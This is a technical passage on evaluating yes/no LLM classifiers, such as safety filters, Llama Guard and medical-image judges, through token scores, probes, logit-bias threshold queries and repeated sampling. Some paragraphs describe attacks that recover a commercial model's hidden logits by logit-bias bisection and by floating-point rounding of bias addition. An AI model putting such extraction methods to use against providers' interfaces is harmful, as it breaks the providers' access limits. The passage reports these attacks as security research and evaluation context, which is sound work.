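Greedy decoding is equivalent to thresholding the token score at 0.5, as long as each verdict has one spelling and one of the two verdicts is always the most probable token. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues, 2026) notes the same equivalence for models that answer yes/no questions about medical images.

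The label's operating point must therefore lie on the recovered curve, as filter A's does at (0.10, 0.80). To check this, an evaluator can run the classifier exactly as its users do, keep the labels, and see whether each one matches the side of 0.5 on which its token score falls. Comparing item by item is safer than comparing only TPR and FPR, because two versions of a prompt can flag different items at the same rates.

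The right scores for filter A must agree with its labels, but agreement alone doesn't show that scores are right. Filter B's scores also agree with all of filter A's labels, yet they give the wrong AUC for filter A. Another reason to think the token score is right is that it reflects the same comparison the decoding software makes when it picks a label.

When a label and its score disagree, one likely cause is that the score adds the probabilities of different spellings, while greedy decoding picks the single most probable token. If "yes" has a probability of 0.30, "Yes" 0.22 and "no" 0.38, greedy decoding writes "no", although the token score for yes is 0.52 / 0.90 = 0.58. The evaluator can restrict the output to one spelling per verdict, or report how many labels this affects.

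Another cause is sampling. If filter A sampled its verdicts at a temperature of 1, choosing only between "yes" and "no", its expected TPR would be 0.75, the average token score of the harmful items, and its expected FPR would be 0.17, the average for the harmless ones. At that FPR, the recovered curve has a TPR of 0.87. The sampled labels' operating point therefore lies well below the curve, and the token scores, with their AUC of 0.916, rank items better than those labels do.

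Disagreement can also come from a mistake, such as using a different system prompt or model version. Gulati and Wunder compared every recomputed score with the value stored when the model gave its verdict, and found an outdated file of probabilities that their version checks had missed. If the labels instead match a different threshold, such as 0.7, someone may have added a bias to one verdict's logit, which doesn't change the classifier's ranking.

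### Wrong tokens and missing tokens

An evaluator who collects spellings automatically can collect too many. In the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, Gulati and Wunder found 765 tokens that matched "no" under a rule that checks only how a token begins, including "not" and "November". Switching to exact matching changed the AUC by at most 0.0011 across six combinations of model and dataset, presumably because "November" rarely gets much probability after a yes/no question. The risk is greater with a loose prompt, where "not" might begin a real answer.

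Commercial interfaces may omit the probability of one answer. OpenAI returns probabilities for at most 20 tokens per position, and sometimes for fewer than the evaluator requested. If the model assigns a very high probability to "yes", every spelling of "no" may be missing from the list.

In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to detect moral themes in text. The model wrote 1 or 0 for each of five themes, such as care and fairness, in a single structured answer. If the opposite digit was among the top 20 tokens, they rescaled the two probabilities to sum to 1. If not, they gave the chosen digit a probability of 1, so all such texts labeled 1 tie at a score of 1 and all those labeled 0 tie at 0.

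The effect of those ties on AUC is easy to bound. Suppose the 52 items in filter A's top row, 50 harmful and 2 harmless, had all received a score of 1 under this rule. They form 50 × 2 = 100 of the 10,000 pairs of a harmful and a harmless item. With half credit, these pairs contribute 0.005 to the AUC, so the true order could raise or lower it by at most 0.005. The ties matter more to a deployer who can tolerate few false alarms. No threshold separates the 2 harmless items from the 50 harmful ones, so the filter either flags nothing or has an FPR of at least 0.02.

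Instead of assigning a probability of 1 when "no" is missing from the list, the evaluator can use the lower limit of the possible scores. A missing token can't be more probable than the last token on the list. If "yes" has a probability of 0.999, the twentieth and last token has 0.00002, and "no" has a single spelling, the token score must be between 0.99998 and 1. The evaluator would then use 0.99998, which reflects how low the listed probabilities went.

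Anyone who copies the *MoVa* procedure should follow its formula rather than its worked example. In the example, a text is labeled 0 for fairness and the digit 1 is missing from the list. *MoVa* gives the final score as 1.0, but the formula gives 0. If code repeated this error and gave filter A's 64 lowest-scoring items a 1 instead of a 0, the filter's AUC would fall from 0.916 to 0.356.

Gulati and Wunder tested the cap by recomputing their scores from only the top 20 tokens. They assigned a neutral 0.5 when neither verdict appeared among them, as happened for at most 7 of 4,883 answers. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0001. This suggests that the cap matters little when the prompt asks for only yes or no, but an evaluator using a different prompt should count the missing verdict tokens before relying on the result.

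### Scores close to 0 and 1

Language models often give extreme token scores. In Gulati and Wunder's six tests, between 68% and 96% of scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Rounding can therefore destroy much of the ranking. For example, log-odds of 6 and 9 correspond to token scores of 0.9975 and 0.9999, both of which round to 1.00 at two decimals. Saving log probabilities, or the difference between the two logits, at full precision is safer.

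Some ties remain even then, because models compute with limited precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, logits between 16 and 32 come only in steps of 0.125, so the same differences between logits recur. On GSM8K, Gemma 3 12B produced only 144 distinct scores for 1,319 answers, and 64 answers shared the most common score. These ties lower the AUC far less than reducing every score to one of two labels does. The same model's AUC was 0.848 from token scores and 0.703 from verdicts.

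Chen and colleagues had a more serious problem with DeepSeek-V3. Its interface returned a log probability of −9999 for every candidate token at every temperature they set. In OpenAI's interface, the same number marks a token outside the top 20. Exponentiating it gives zero, so each DeepSeek score was exactly 0 or 1. An AUC computed from such scores is again balanced accuracy, even though the evaluator appears to have used token probabilities. Chen and colleagues noticed the problem and computed AUC only for other models. An evaluator can detect it in any test set by counting the distinct scores.

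### A preference for one answer

A model may lean towards "no" regardless of the item. If this shifts every item's log-odds by the same amount, it doesn't change the items' order or the AUC, but it does change the labels, sometimes many of them.

In the clearest example, Wienholt and colleagues tested Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma, each in two sizes, on six sets of medical images: two of chest X-rays, two of skin lesions, one of retinas and one of tissue samples. They prompted the models about one finding at a time and requested a single "yes" or "no". The researchers read the probabilities of both answers from one pass of the model and normalized them. They chose thresholds on validation images and measured results on separate test images.

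When asked whether a chest X-ray was free of findings, the larger MedGemma answered "no" for every X-ray in the test set. Its TPR and FPR were both 0, so an AUC computed from its labels would be 0.5, no better than chance, but the AUC from its token scores was 0.921. The table shows this question and two others from the same dataset, CheXpert. Each chosen threshold maximized TPR minus FPR on the validation images.

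| Question | TPR and FPR at 0.5 | AUC from labels | Chosen threshold | TPR and FPR there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.945, 0.304 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.700, 0.100 | 0.80 | 0.072 | 0.850, 0.208 |
| Support devices | 0.994, 0.892 | 0.55 | 0.899 | 0.740, 0.181 |

The best threshold was below 0.5 for 11 of the 13 questions where one could be chosen, so the model leaned towards "no". The prompt's instruction to answer "no" if the evidence was indeterminate may have contributed to this.

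The thresholds also show why scores from different questions shouldn't go into one ranking. A score of 0.05 is high for "no finding" and very low for "support devices". Similarly, a safety filter with separate questions about weapons, self-harm and fraud could have a good AUC for each question but a poor AUC for the pooled scores.

Wienholt and colleagues also compared the token score with the raw probability of "yes" and with a probability that the model wrote out as text. These are the average AUCs for the larger MedGemma:

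| Dataset | Token score | Raw P(yes) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.743 |
| MIMIC (chest X-rays) | 0.658 | 0.666 | 0.625 |
| DERM12345 (skin) | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.547 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.654 | 0.607 | 0.542 |
| G1020 (retina) | 0.494 | 0.489 | 0.487 |
| NCT-CRC-HE (tissue) | 0.783 | 0.796 | 0.642 |

Normalizing helped significantly on three datasets, while the raw probability was slightly but significantly better on MIMIC and NCT-CRC-HE. Thresholding the raw probability doesn't generally reproduce the model's answers, so only the normalized score describes the original yes/no classifier, even where the raw probability does better. On the retina images, none of the three methods did better than chance. The model could not do that task, so moving the threshold would not have helped.

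These results come from open models tested on medical images, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to safety filters. The main finding should carry over, because it depends only on how a model turns two probabilities into a one-word answer. A filter that looks useless from its labels may therefore still rank items well.

A bias towards "yes" or "no" is more harmful when it varies from item to item. If long messages push a model towards "yes" whether or not they are dangerous, the ranking of messages changes and AUC falls. The lower AUC reflects a real weakness of the classifier, so an evaluator measuring the classifier as it stands should not correct for it.

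### Category scores for Llama Guard

The procedure above works for Llama Guard's overall verdict, with "unsafe" and "safe" in place of "yes" and "no". A typical answer is "unsafe" followed by "S1, S3", where each code stands for a type of harm. These categories are harder to score because a category that the model doesn't list has no verdict token of its own.

Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, compared three ways to score a category:

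- The conditional probability is the probability of the category's code at the point where the model writes it. Llama Guard splits "S1" into "S" and "1", so they used the probability of the last piece.
- The joint probability multiplies the probabilities of all tokens up to and including that code.
- The marginal probability adds up the probabilities of all possible answers that contain the code. There are far too many to list, so their program follows only the likelier continuations, to a limited length.

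Suppose that, for one text, Llama Guard gives "safe" a probability of 0.60 and "unsafe" 0.40, and would write S1 first in half of its "unsafe" answers. Greedy decoding writes "safe" with no category code. The marginal probability of S1 is at least 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, while for a harmless recipe it might be 0.001. The marginal method therefore ranks that text above the recipe, but the other two methods cannot separate them.

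| Model | Test set | Greedy output | Conditional | Joint | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | Synthetic | – | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.824 |
| Llama Guard 2 | BeaverTails | – | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Synthetic | – | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.906 |
| Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails | – | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.805 |

The figures are AUCs averaged over categories. Praharaj and Kasundra report F1 for greedy output but leave its AUC blank, which avoids presenting balanced accuracy as an AUC computed from scores.

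Other language models wrote the roughly 2,300 synthetic test items, each meant to violate at least two or three categories. None of the items are harmless, so Llama Guard 3's AUC of 0.906 measures how well it tells one kind of harm from another. Every method scores lower on BeaverTails, a public benchmark.

The marginal score also fails the check against the labels. Llama Guard 3's F1 on the synthetic set was 0.701 with greedy output and 0.768 with marginal probabilities, so the two must have assigned different categories to some items. They differ because greedy decoding follows a single path. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.55 and S1 then has 0.60, greedy decoding lists S1 even though that path has a probability of only 0.33. The marginal AUC describes the same model with a better way of reading out categories, so it measures a ranking that users who see only the greedy answer don't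 get.

### Which commercial interfaces return token probabilities

All of this requires token probabilities, which newer commercial models often don't return. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide current in late November 2026, developers must remove the log-probability settings unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but the two most capable models in the guide, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, don't.

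An evaluator could therefore get token scores from GPT-6 Luna by turning off reasoning. But if the deployed filter uses reasoning, those scores come from a different classifier, and comparing them with the deployed filter's labels would probably show that they differ. Scores read after the model has reasoned have other problems.

Even with reasoning off, support for log probabilities has been uneven. In the spring 2026 forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user tested four models, and all of them returned the log probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned alternatives, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when the user asked for two or more. A later post found that GPT-5.4 now returned 20 but GPT-5.4 mini failed. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted confidence scores for classification labels reported a failure that is easier to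 miss. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned an empty list whenever the request enforced a fixed JSON format, while GPT-4.1 returned the probabilities with the same format.

Older models are only a short-term solution. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, along with GPT-4o-mini, which Chen and colleagues used. Anyone who needs token scores from these models will need to save them before then.

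Sending a few items with the deployed filter's exact settings shows whether a provider returns plausible probabilities for both verdicts. If it doesn't, biasing a verdict token's logit may still give indirect access to the score.

A few products return a graded decision directly. OpenAI's moderation model gives a numerical score for each category of harm, but those scores don't measure how another model ranks items when prompted for a yes or no. Wienholt and colleagues also describe Jev, a proprietary model from TypeSafe AI that returns decisions with probabilities instead of text. They cite a benchmark on 37 datasets in which Jev ranked cases well, although 0.5 was a poor threshold for its probabilities.

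### Training a new classifier on the model's insides

With an open model, an evaluator can examine activations as well as the verdict tokens. Activations are the thousands of internal values the model computes before it produces any logits. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on these values.

Gulati and Wunder trained probes to predict whether an answer to a mathematics problem was correct. They gave the judging prompt to three open models and recorded the output of every attention head (a component that carries information between positions in the text) at the last position before the verdict. They used thousands of answers already marked right or wrong to select the 32 heads whose outputs best separated right answers from wrong ones. They trained a small neural network on those outputs five times, each from a different random starting point, and averaged the results.

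| Model and problem set | AUC from labels | AUC from token score | AUC from probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 |

The probe had a higher AUC than the token score in five of the six tests. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, its AUC was slightly lower, but the difference was within sampling error. Gulati and Wunder focused more on the case where a human can review only the 5% of answers that look most doubtful. Under that limit, the probe found more of the errors than the token score in all six tests, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. Even for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the gain was 9.3 points.

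The probe's advantage depended on having training data from the same setting. Training it on one problem set and testing it on the other lowered its AUC by 0.04 to 0.27, and the untrained token score then did better in five of six cases. The two sets also differed in numerical precision and permitted answer length, so the drop isn't due to the change of problems alone.

Hu, Piet and colleagues had earlier tried a similar idea on harmful prompts in *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024). They noticed that a chat model gives words such as "Sorry" higher logits at the start of its reply when the prompt is toxic, even if it goes on to comply. They trained a logistic regression on the logits of every token in Llama 2's vocabulary at that first position, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. Their training data came from ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, and included 384 toxic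 ones.

On ToxicChat's test prompts, Hu and colleagues' detector caught 42.5% of toxic prompts at an FPR of 0.1%, while Llama Guard caught 5.3%. They scored Llama Guard fairly, by subtracting its "safe" logit from its "unsafe" logit, which gives the log-odds of the token score. But their detector had been trained on prompts from the same source, and Llama Guard was using its default instructions. Much of the gain seems to come from that training, since the logit of "Cannot" alone, with no training, caught 8.3%. With 4,721 harmless test prompts, an FPR of 0.1% allows only four false alarms, so a few unusual prompts could change the result considerably.

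Both detectors may be useful, but neither gives the AUC of the original yes/no classifier. A probe's ranking depends on the labeled examples its developers chose, whereas the token score is fixed before anyone checks which items are harmful. A probe can also rank a message the filter passed above one it flagged, and then no threshold on the probe reproduces the filter's labels. Hu and colleagues' detector is even further from the original classifier, because Llama 2 was replying to the prompts and had not been asked to classify them.

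An evaluator can use labeled data to calibrate the token scores without changing the classifier's AUC, as long as the calibration function is strictly increasing.

Suppose a probe trained on filter B's activations reached an AUC of 0.95. A deployer who can run the probe would have a better detector and could report 0.95 as the probe's AUC. Filter B's own token score would still take only two values, and its AUC would still be 0.85.

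## Moving the hidden threshold: AUC from one-bit queries

An evaluator who can add a constant to the logit of "yes" can recover much of filter A's ROC curve without seeing any probabilities.

### Turning a verdict into a threshold test

With greedy decoding, the filter answers "yes" when the "yes" logit z₊ is at least as large as the "no" logit z₋. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the token score is at least t. The log-odds of the score are z₊ − z₋, so the score is at least t exactly when

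z₊ − z₋ ≥ log(t / (1 − t))

Rearranging gives

z₊ + b ≥ z₋, where b = −log(t / (1 − t))

If the evaluator adds b to the "yes" logit, the filter answers "yes" exactly when the score is at least t. A threshold of 0.5 needs no bias, so the filter gives its ordinary verdict. A threshold of 0.8 needs a bias of −1.39, and a threshold of 0.1 needs +2.20.

The message with a token score of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85, so its ordinary verdict is "yes". With a bias of −1.39, "yes" falls 0.54 behind "no" and the verdict changes to "no". The two replies show that the score is at least 0.5 but below 0.8.

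### Locating each score by bisection

More queries on the same message narrow the range further. Bisection starts with a wide range of possible log-odds, say from −15 to 15, and tests the midpoint of the remaining range each time. For this message, the first query tests 0 and gets a "yes". The next four test 7.5, 3.75, 1.88 and 0.94, and all get a "no". The log-odds must now be between 0 and 0.94, which means a score between 0.50 and 0.72. Two more queries narrow the score to between 0.67 and 0.72.

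*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) used this kind of search to attack commercial models. An earlier version of the attack combined token biases with the log probabilities that the interface returned. After the researchers disclosed it, OpenAI stopped biases from affecting the reported top log probabilities. The researchers then showed that an attacker could still recover the logits from the chosen tokens alone by bisection, though this took more queries.

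An evaluator who needs only AUC can stop once the search has separated the items, without finding each score precisely. On filter A, five queries per item are enough to tell all five scores apart. That takes 1,000 queries for the 200 items and gives an AUC of exactly 0.916.

### One query per item

Plaud and colleagues asked what an evaluator can learn from a single query per item, the same number as in an ordinary test run. In their setting, the evaluator knows each item's true label, chooses one threshold for it and receives a one-bit answer. The evaluator can't determine an item's exact score from one bit, but can combine the bits from many items to measure properties of the whole set.

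Plaud and colleagues first set out to estimate calibration error, the average gap between a score and the fraction of items with that score that are positive. The usual method sorts items into bins by score, which is impossible when the scores are hidden. They instead count the items above a bin's lower edge and subtract the number above its upper edge.

For example, filter A's bin from 0.5 to 0.8 has a midpoint of 0.65, which stands in for the hidden scores. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags 90 items, 80 of them harmful. That is 80 − 0.65 × 90 = 21.5 more harmful items than expected if every flagged item scored 0.65. At 0.8, it flags 52 items, 50 of them harmful, for an excess of 16.2. The difference of 5.3 items is the excess inside the bin, and because it is positive, the filter is underconfident there.

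Getting both counts would require two queries per item. Plaud and colleagues avoid this by splitting the items at random into groups, one for each threshold, and scaling up each group's result. They then sum the absolute values of the bins' contributions.

The estimate converges slowly on the true calibration error. With N items and M bins, its mean squared error is at most a constant times M³/N + 1/M². The first term comes from sampling noise and the second from the width of the bins. The bound shrinks fastest when M grows as N^(1/5), which gives a squared error of order N^(−2/5). With visible scores, the corresponding bound is M/N + 1/M², which gives a squared error of order N^(−2/3). At these rates, cutting the squared error to a tenth would take about 32 times as many items with scores, but about 316 times as many with single bits. These rates are upper bounds. In simulations, the one-bit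 error fell as N^(−0.41) for a perfectly calibrated classifier, close to the bound, and faster for miscalibrated ones.

The second target was proper scoring rules, which are loss functions that a forecaster minimizes, on average, by reporting honest probabilities. One example is the Brier score, which gives a harmful item with a score of 0.7 a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The evaluator can estimate this loss by drawing t at random between 0 and 1 and recording 2(1 − t) if the filter answers "no", or zero if it answers "yes". The filter answers "no" only when t is above 0.7, and averaging the recorded loss over all values of t gives exactly 0.09. For a harmless item, the evaluator records a loss of 2t if the filter answers "yes".

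The estimate is unbiased, and the random thresholds add at most 1/(3N) to its variance. Log loss, another proper scoring rule, is harder to estimate because a single confident mistake can produce a very large loss, and the variance added by random thresholds has no upper limit.

The third target was temperature scaling, which divides all log-odds by one number chosen to minimize log loss. A direct one-bit version of this loss falls to zero as the scaling pushes every score towards 0.5, so minimizing it can pick the wrong temperature. Plaud and colleagues fixed this by measuring the loss relative to a constant prediction of 0.5. Temperature scaling leaves the AUC unchanged.

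### Tests on four open models

The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on two datasets. The first was BoolQ, with 3,270 yes/no questions. The second was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that they turned into 56,168 true/false questions by pairing each question with each of its four answers. Because the models were open, the researchers could compare the one-bit estimates with results from the actual scores.

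The models answered A or B, and the researchers randomized which letter meant "true". Swapping the letters changed the probability of answering "true" by an average of 23 percentage points for Mistral and 20 for Llama, but only 6 for Qwen and 4 for Gemma.

This table shows the typical error (root mean squared) in estimating each model's calibration error. The last three columns are for bisection with one, four and eight queries per item.

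| Model and dataset | Calibration error from scores | One-bit estimate | Bisection, 1 | Bisection, 4 | Bisection, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BoolQ | 0.218 | 0.025 | 0.101 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Llama, BoolQ | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.271 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | 0.265 | 0.011 | 0.192 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Qwen, BoolQ | 0.346 | 0.057 | 0.040 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 0.131 | 0.001 | 0.133 | 0.004 | <0.001 |
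| Llama, MMLU | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 0.145 | 0.001 | 0.240 | 0.021 | <0.001 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.194 | 0.021 | 0.045 | 0.001 | <0.001 |

With one query per item, the one-bit estimate was more accurate than every other method, including repeated sampling and stated confidence, in six of the eight cases. Both exceptions involved Qwen, whose scores cluster near 0 and 1. Averaged over the models, bisection needed four or five queries per item to match the one-bit estimate. For temperature scaling, one query per item recovered over 98% of the improvement that visible scores would give, and bisection needed five or six queries to do as well.

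Most of these results come from simulated replies. Plaud and colleagues ran 4,000 real queries with biased logits, at thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, and every reply matched the one predicted from the scores. They then computed the remaining replies from the scores, which is reasonable given that match. However, they ran all the real queries on open models they controlled, and none through a commercial interface.

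### From calibration to AUC

Plaud and colleagues do not estimate AUC. The extension below is not from their paper, although it uses the same random split.

1. Choose a few thresholds.
2. Divide the harmful items at random into equal groups, one per threshold, and do the same with the harmless items.
3. Query each item once, with the bias for its group's threshold.
4. At each threshold, take the share of harmful items with a "yes" as the TPR and the share of harmless items with a "yes" as the FPR.
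5. Add the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), join all the points in order of threshold and compute the area.

For filter A, thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 fall in the four gaps between its five scores. The table gives the exact rates and one possible random result, with 25 harmful and 25 harmless items in each group.

| Threshold | Bias on "yes" | Exact TPR | Exact FPR | Harmful flagged, of 25 | Harmless flagged, of 25 |
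|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1.39 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 19 | 2 |
| 0.3 | +0.85 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 23 | 5 |
| 0.1 | +2.20 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 24 | 11 |

The exact rates are the points on filter A's full ROC curve, so they give an AUC of 0.916. The random result gives 0.913.

A filter with many distinct scores would have a smooth curve, and straight lines between four points would cut off some of the area under it. For example, under the equal-variance normal model that fits filter A's labels, the true AUC is 0.933. Four points at the FPRs in the table would give 0.921, while the labels alone give 0.85.

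Extra points also narrow the possible range of AUC, even without assuming the curve is concave. If the curve only has to rise through the four exact points, the area under it must be between 0.876 and 0.956. With the single point from the labels, the range was 0.72 to 0.98.

### The cost of splitting the items

Each threshold now gets a quarter of the items, so the standard errors of its TPR and FPR double. At the 0.5 threshold, the standard error rises from 0.04 to 0.08 for TPR and from 0.03 to 0.06 for FPR. The standard error of the AUC rises less, from 0.020 with visible scores to about 0.028. About 95% of the estimates would fall between 0.86 and 0.97. The evaluator would need roughly twice as many items to match the precision of visible scores.

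This penalty is mild compared with the slow convergence of the calibration error estimate. That estimate sums absolute values, so noise in each bin pushes the total upward. In the area under the ROC curve, an overestimate at one threshold can cancel an underestimate at another. Using more thresholds leaves fewer items for each, but each threshold also accounts for a thinner slice of the area. These two effects roughly balance until each threshold has very few items.

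Because each threshold is tested on different items, a laxer threshold can flag a smaller share of harmless items by chance, which makes the joined line run backward for a stretch. The evaluator should still keep the points in order of threshold and count the area under that stretch as negative. Averaged over all random splits, the result is exactly the area from querying every item at every threshold. Rearranging the points to remove the backward stretch can introduce a bias.

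An evaluator who already has ordinary verdicts can use them to make the extra query more informative. If filter A flags an item at 0.5, it would also flag it at 0.3, so asking again at 0.3 would add no information. The evaluator can instead send all 90 flagged items with the bias for 0.8 and split the 110 unflagged items at random between 0.3 and 0.1. This takes 400 queries in total, including the original verdicts, and gives a standard error of about 0.021, almost as low as with visible scores. Plaud and colleagues leave open how best to use extra queries when measuring calibration.

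### Spacing thresholds in log-odds

Evenly spaced probabilities make poor thresholds when token scores cluster near 0 and 1, as they did in Gulati and Wunder's tests. Thresholds such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would all fall where there are few scores, so the resulting AUC would be close to balanced accuracy.

Tripling filter A's log-odds makes its scores more extreme without changing their order. The five scores become about 0.00001, 0.015, 0.23, 0.93 and 0.99997. Two of the four gaps between scores now contain none of the original thresholds, so even exact rates give an AUC of only 0.885. Thresholds at log-odds of −6, −2, 2 and 6 (probabilities of about 0.002, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.998) fall one in each gap and give an AUC of 0.916 again.

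Plaud and colleagues found a similar pattern when estimating log loss. Drawing thresholds more often near 0 and 1 reduced the typical error for Qwen on BoolQ from about 1.15 to 0.26. Evenly distributed thresholds were slightly better for Llama, so the best choice depends on the model. A pilot run can show where a filter's replies change from "yes" to "no", and the evaluator can then place more thresholds there.

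### What the interface must allow

The derivation assumes greedy decoding. If the software samples its answers instead, a score just below the threshold gets a "yes" almost half the time, so a single reply no longer reliably indicates whether the score is above the threshold.

Each verdict must also be a single token, and the bias must change only the comparison between the two verdicts. Plaud and colleagues added 50 to the logits of both A and B, which made every other token very unlikely. They then added the threshold bias to the token for "true". The largest threshold bias in their experiments was about 11.5, so the totals stayed well within the range that OpenAI allows.

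An evaluator of filter A should keep its original prompt and bias one spelling each of "yes" and "no". The large effect of swapping letters on Mistral and Llama suggests that changing the answers to the letters "A" and "B" would create a different classifier. When both tokens get the same bias, the replies should match the filter's usual answers. If they do, the biased queries are moving the original classifier's threshold.

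Rounding can make the comparison less precise. If a server adds the bias in bfloat16, results between 64 and 128 come only in steps of 0.5, so adding a common bias of 50 to a logit of 20 loses much of the logit's precision. The servers in the 4,000-query test showed no such problem, but commercial providers don't generally publish the precision they use at this step. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, an attacker can use this rounding to recover the original logits, not only the differences between them. Providers therefore have a security reason to restrict the bias setting.

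### Which models accept a token bias

OpenAI's newest models don't meet the conditions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* (current in November 2026) tells developers to omit the temperature setting, so they can't request greedy decoding. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't support a reasoning effort of "none". These models reason before they give a verdict, so an evaluator can't compare the two verdict tokens directly after the prompt.

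It is less clear whether models that can answer without reasoning, such as GPT-6 Luna, accept a token bias. OpenAI's general reference page describes the setting but doesn't list the models that accept it. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, lists token bias, temperature and log probabilities as unsupported on reasoning models, but its page only covers models up to GPT-5.5. Support for temperature may be changing, since a user in the forum thread *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* reports that more reasoning models now accept it when reasoning is off.

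Turning reasoning off can also fail. In *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, users found that when they capped the length of GPT-5.4's answer, the model reasoned anyway, used all the allowed tokens doing so, and returned an empty reply. An evaluator who wants a one-word verdict might well set such a cap. One user suggested switching to OpenAI's newer Responses interface, but the evaluator would have to check whether that interface accepts a token bias.

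One OpenAI model, gpt-5-chat-latest, seems to have suited the method well. It is a version of GPT-5 without reasoning. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user posted code that set a token bias and a temperature of 0 on this model, and noted that log probabilities were unavailable. The user also commented that the bias worked only at a temperature of 0 or 1. OpenAI scheduled the model to shut down on July 23, 2026.

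Evaluators don't need this method for GPT-4.1 or open-weight models, because they can read the token scores directly. Threshold queries are most useful when an interface hides probabilities but allows both greedy decoding and a token bias. Few of OpenAI's current models appear to offer that combination.

O_P asked for a logit_bias setting in the Gemini interface in a post on Google's developer forum, *We need a logit_bias parameter*, and gave yes/no answers as one use. Someone replied in 2025, promising to pass the request to the product team.

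A quick test is a more reliable way to check whether an interface applies the bias than reading its documentation. According to OpenAI, a bias of 100 on a token should force the model to choose it. If the evaluator adds 100 to "no" for a message that the filter normally flags, and the answer is still "yes", the interface is not applying the bias.

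## Repeated sampling and prompts of graded strictness

If an interface offers neither token probabilities nor a usable token bias, the evaluator can still send the same item repeatedly or change the instruction. Repeated sampling estimates the original classifier's underlying score, but changing the instruction may produce a different classifier, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### The share of "yes" replies

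Suppose the evaluator samples K replies to the same prompt at a temperature of 1 and uses the share of "yes" replies as the item's score. If the token score is s and every reply is a verdict, the number of "yes" replies follows a binomial distribution:

P(k "yes" replies out of K) = C(K, k) × s^k × (1 − s)^(K − k)

Here C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies out of K. The share is an unbiased estimate of the token score s, with a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/K). For a token score of 0.7, the standard error is 0.20 with five replies and 0.05 with a hundred. The evaluator should leave out replies that are neither "yes" nor "no", because including them would give the message from the first example a share near 0.63 instead of its token score of 0.70.

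*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that grades answers with numbers. The method samples eight grades in one API call and averages them to estimate the expected grade.

An unbiased score for each item does not give an unbiased AUC. The share of yes replies among K samples has only K + 1 possible values, which creates ties, and sampling noise puts some pairs in the wrong order. For example, if a harmful item has a token score of 0.7 and a harmless one has 0.4, the token scores always rank the pair correctly. With five replies per item, the shares rank it correctly about 75% of the time, tie 15% and reverse it 9%.

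With K = 1, the AUC is the balanced accuracy of sampled labels. Their expected TPR and FPR are the mean token scores of the harmful and harmless items, so:

expected AUC from one sampled reply = (1 + mean score of harmful items − mean score of harmless items) / 2

For filter A, this is (1 + 0.748 − 0.167) / 2 = 0.790. The greedy label has a higher AUC, 0.85, because sampling sometimes gives the less probable verdict. The table shows how filter A's expected AUC rises with more replies.

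| Replies per item | Expected AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.790 |
| 2 | 0.849 |
| 3 | 0.872 |
| 5 | 0.892 |
| 10 | 0.907 |
| Limit | 0.916 |

The gap between the measured AUC and its limit of 0.916 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K. An evaluator who doesn't know the limit can recompute AUC from the first two replies, the first three and so on. If AUC is still rising at the last reply, K was too small. Sampling noise can also raise AUC. If a classifier tended to score harmful items slightly below harmless ones, noise would raise AUC by blurring that order.

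Users can act on the count as well. If a deployer of filter A samples five replies per message, each possible rule gives an operating point:

| "Yes" replies needed to flag | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| At least 4 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| At least 3 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| At least 2 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| At least 1 | 0.94 | 0.38 |

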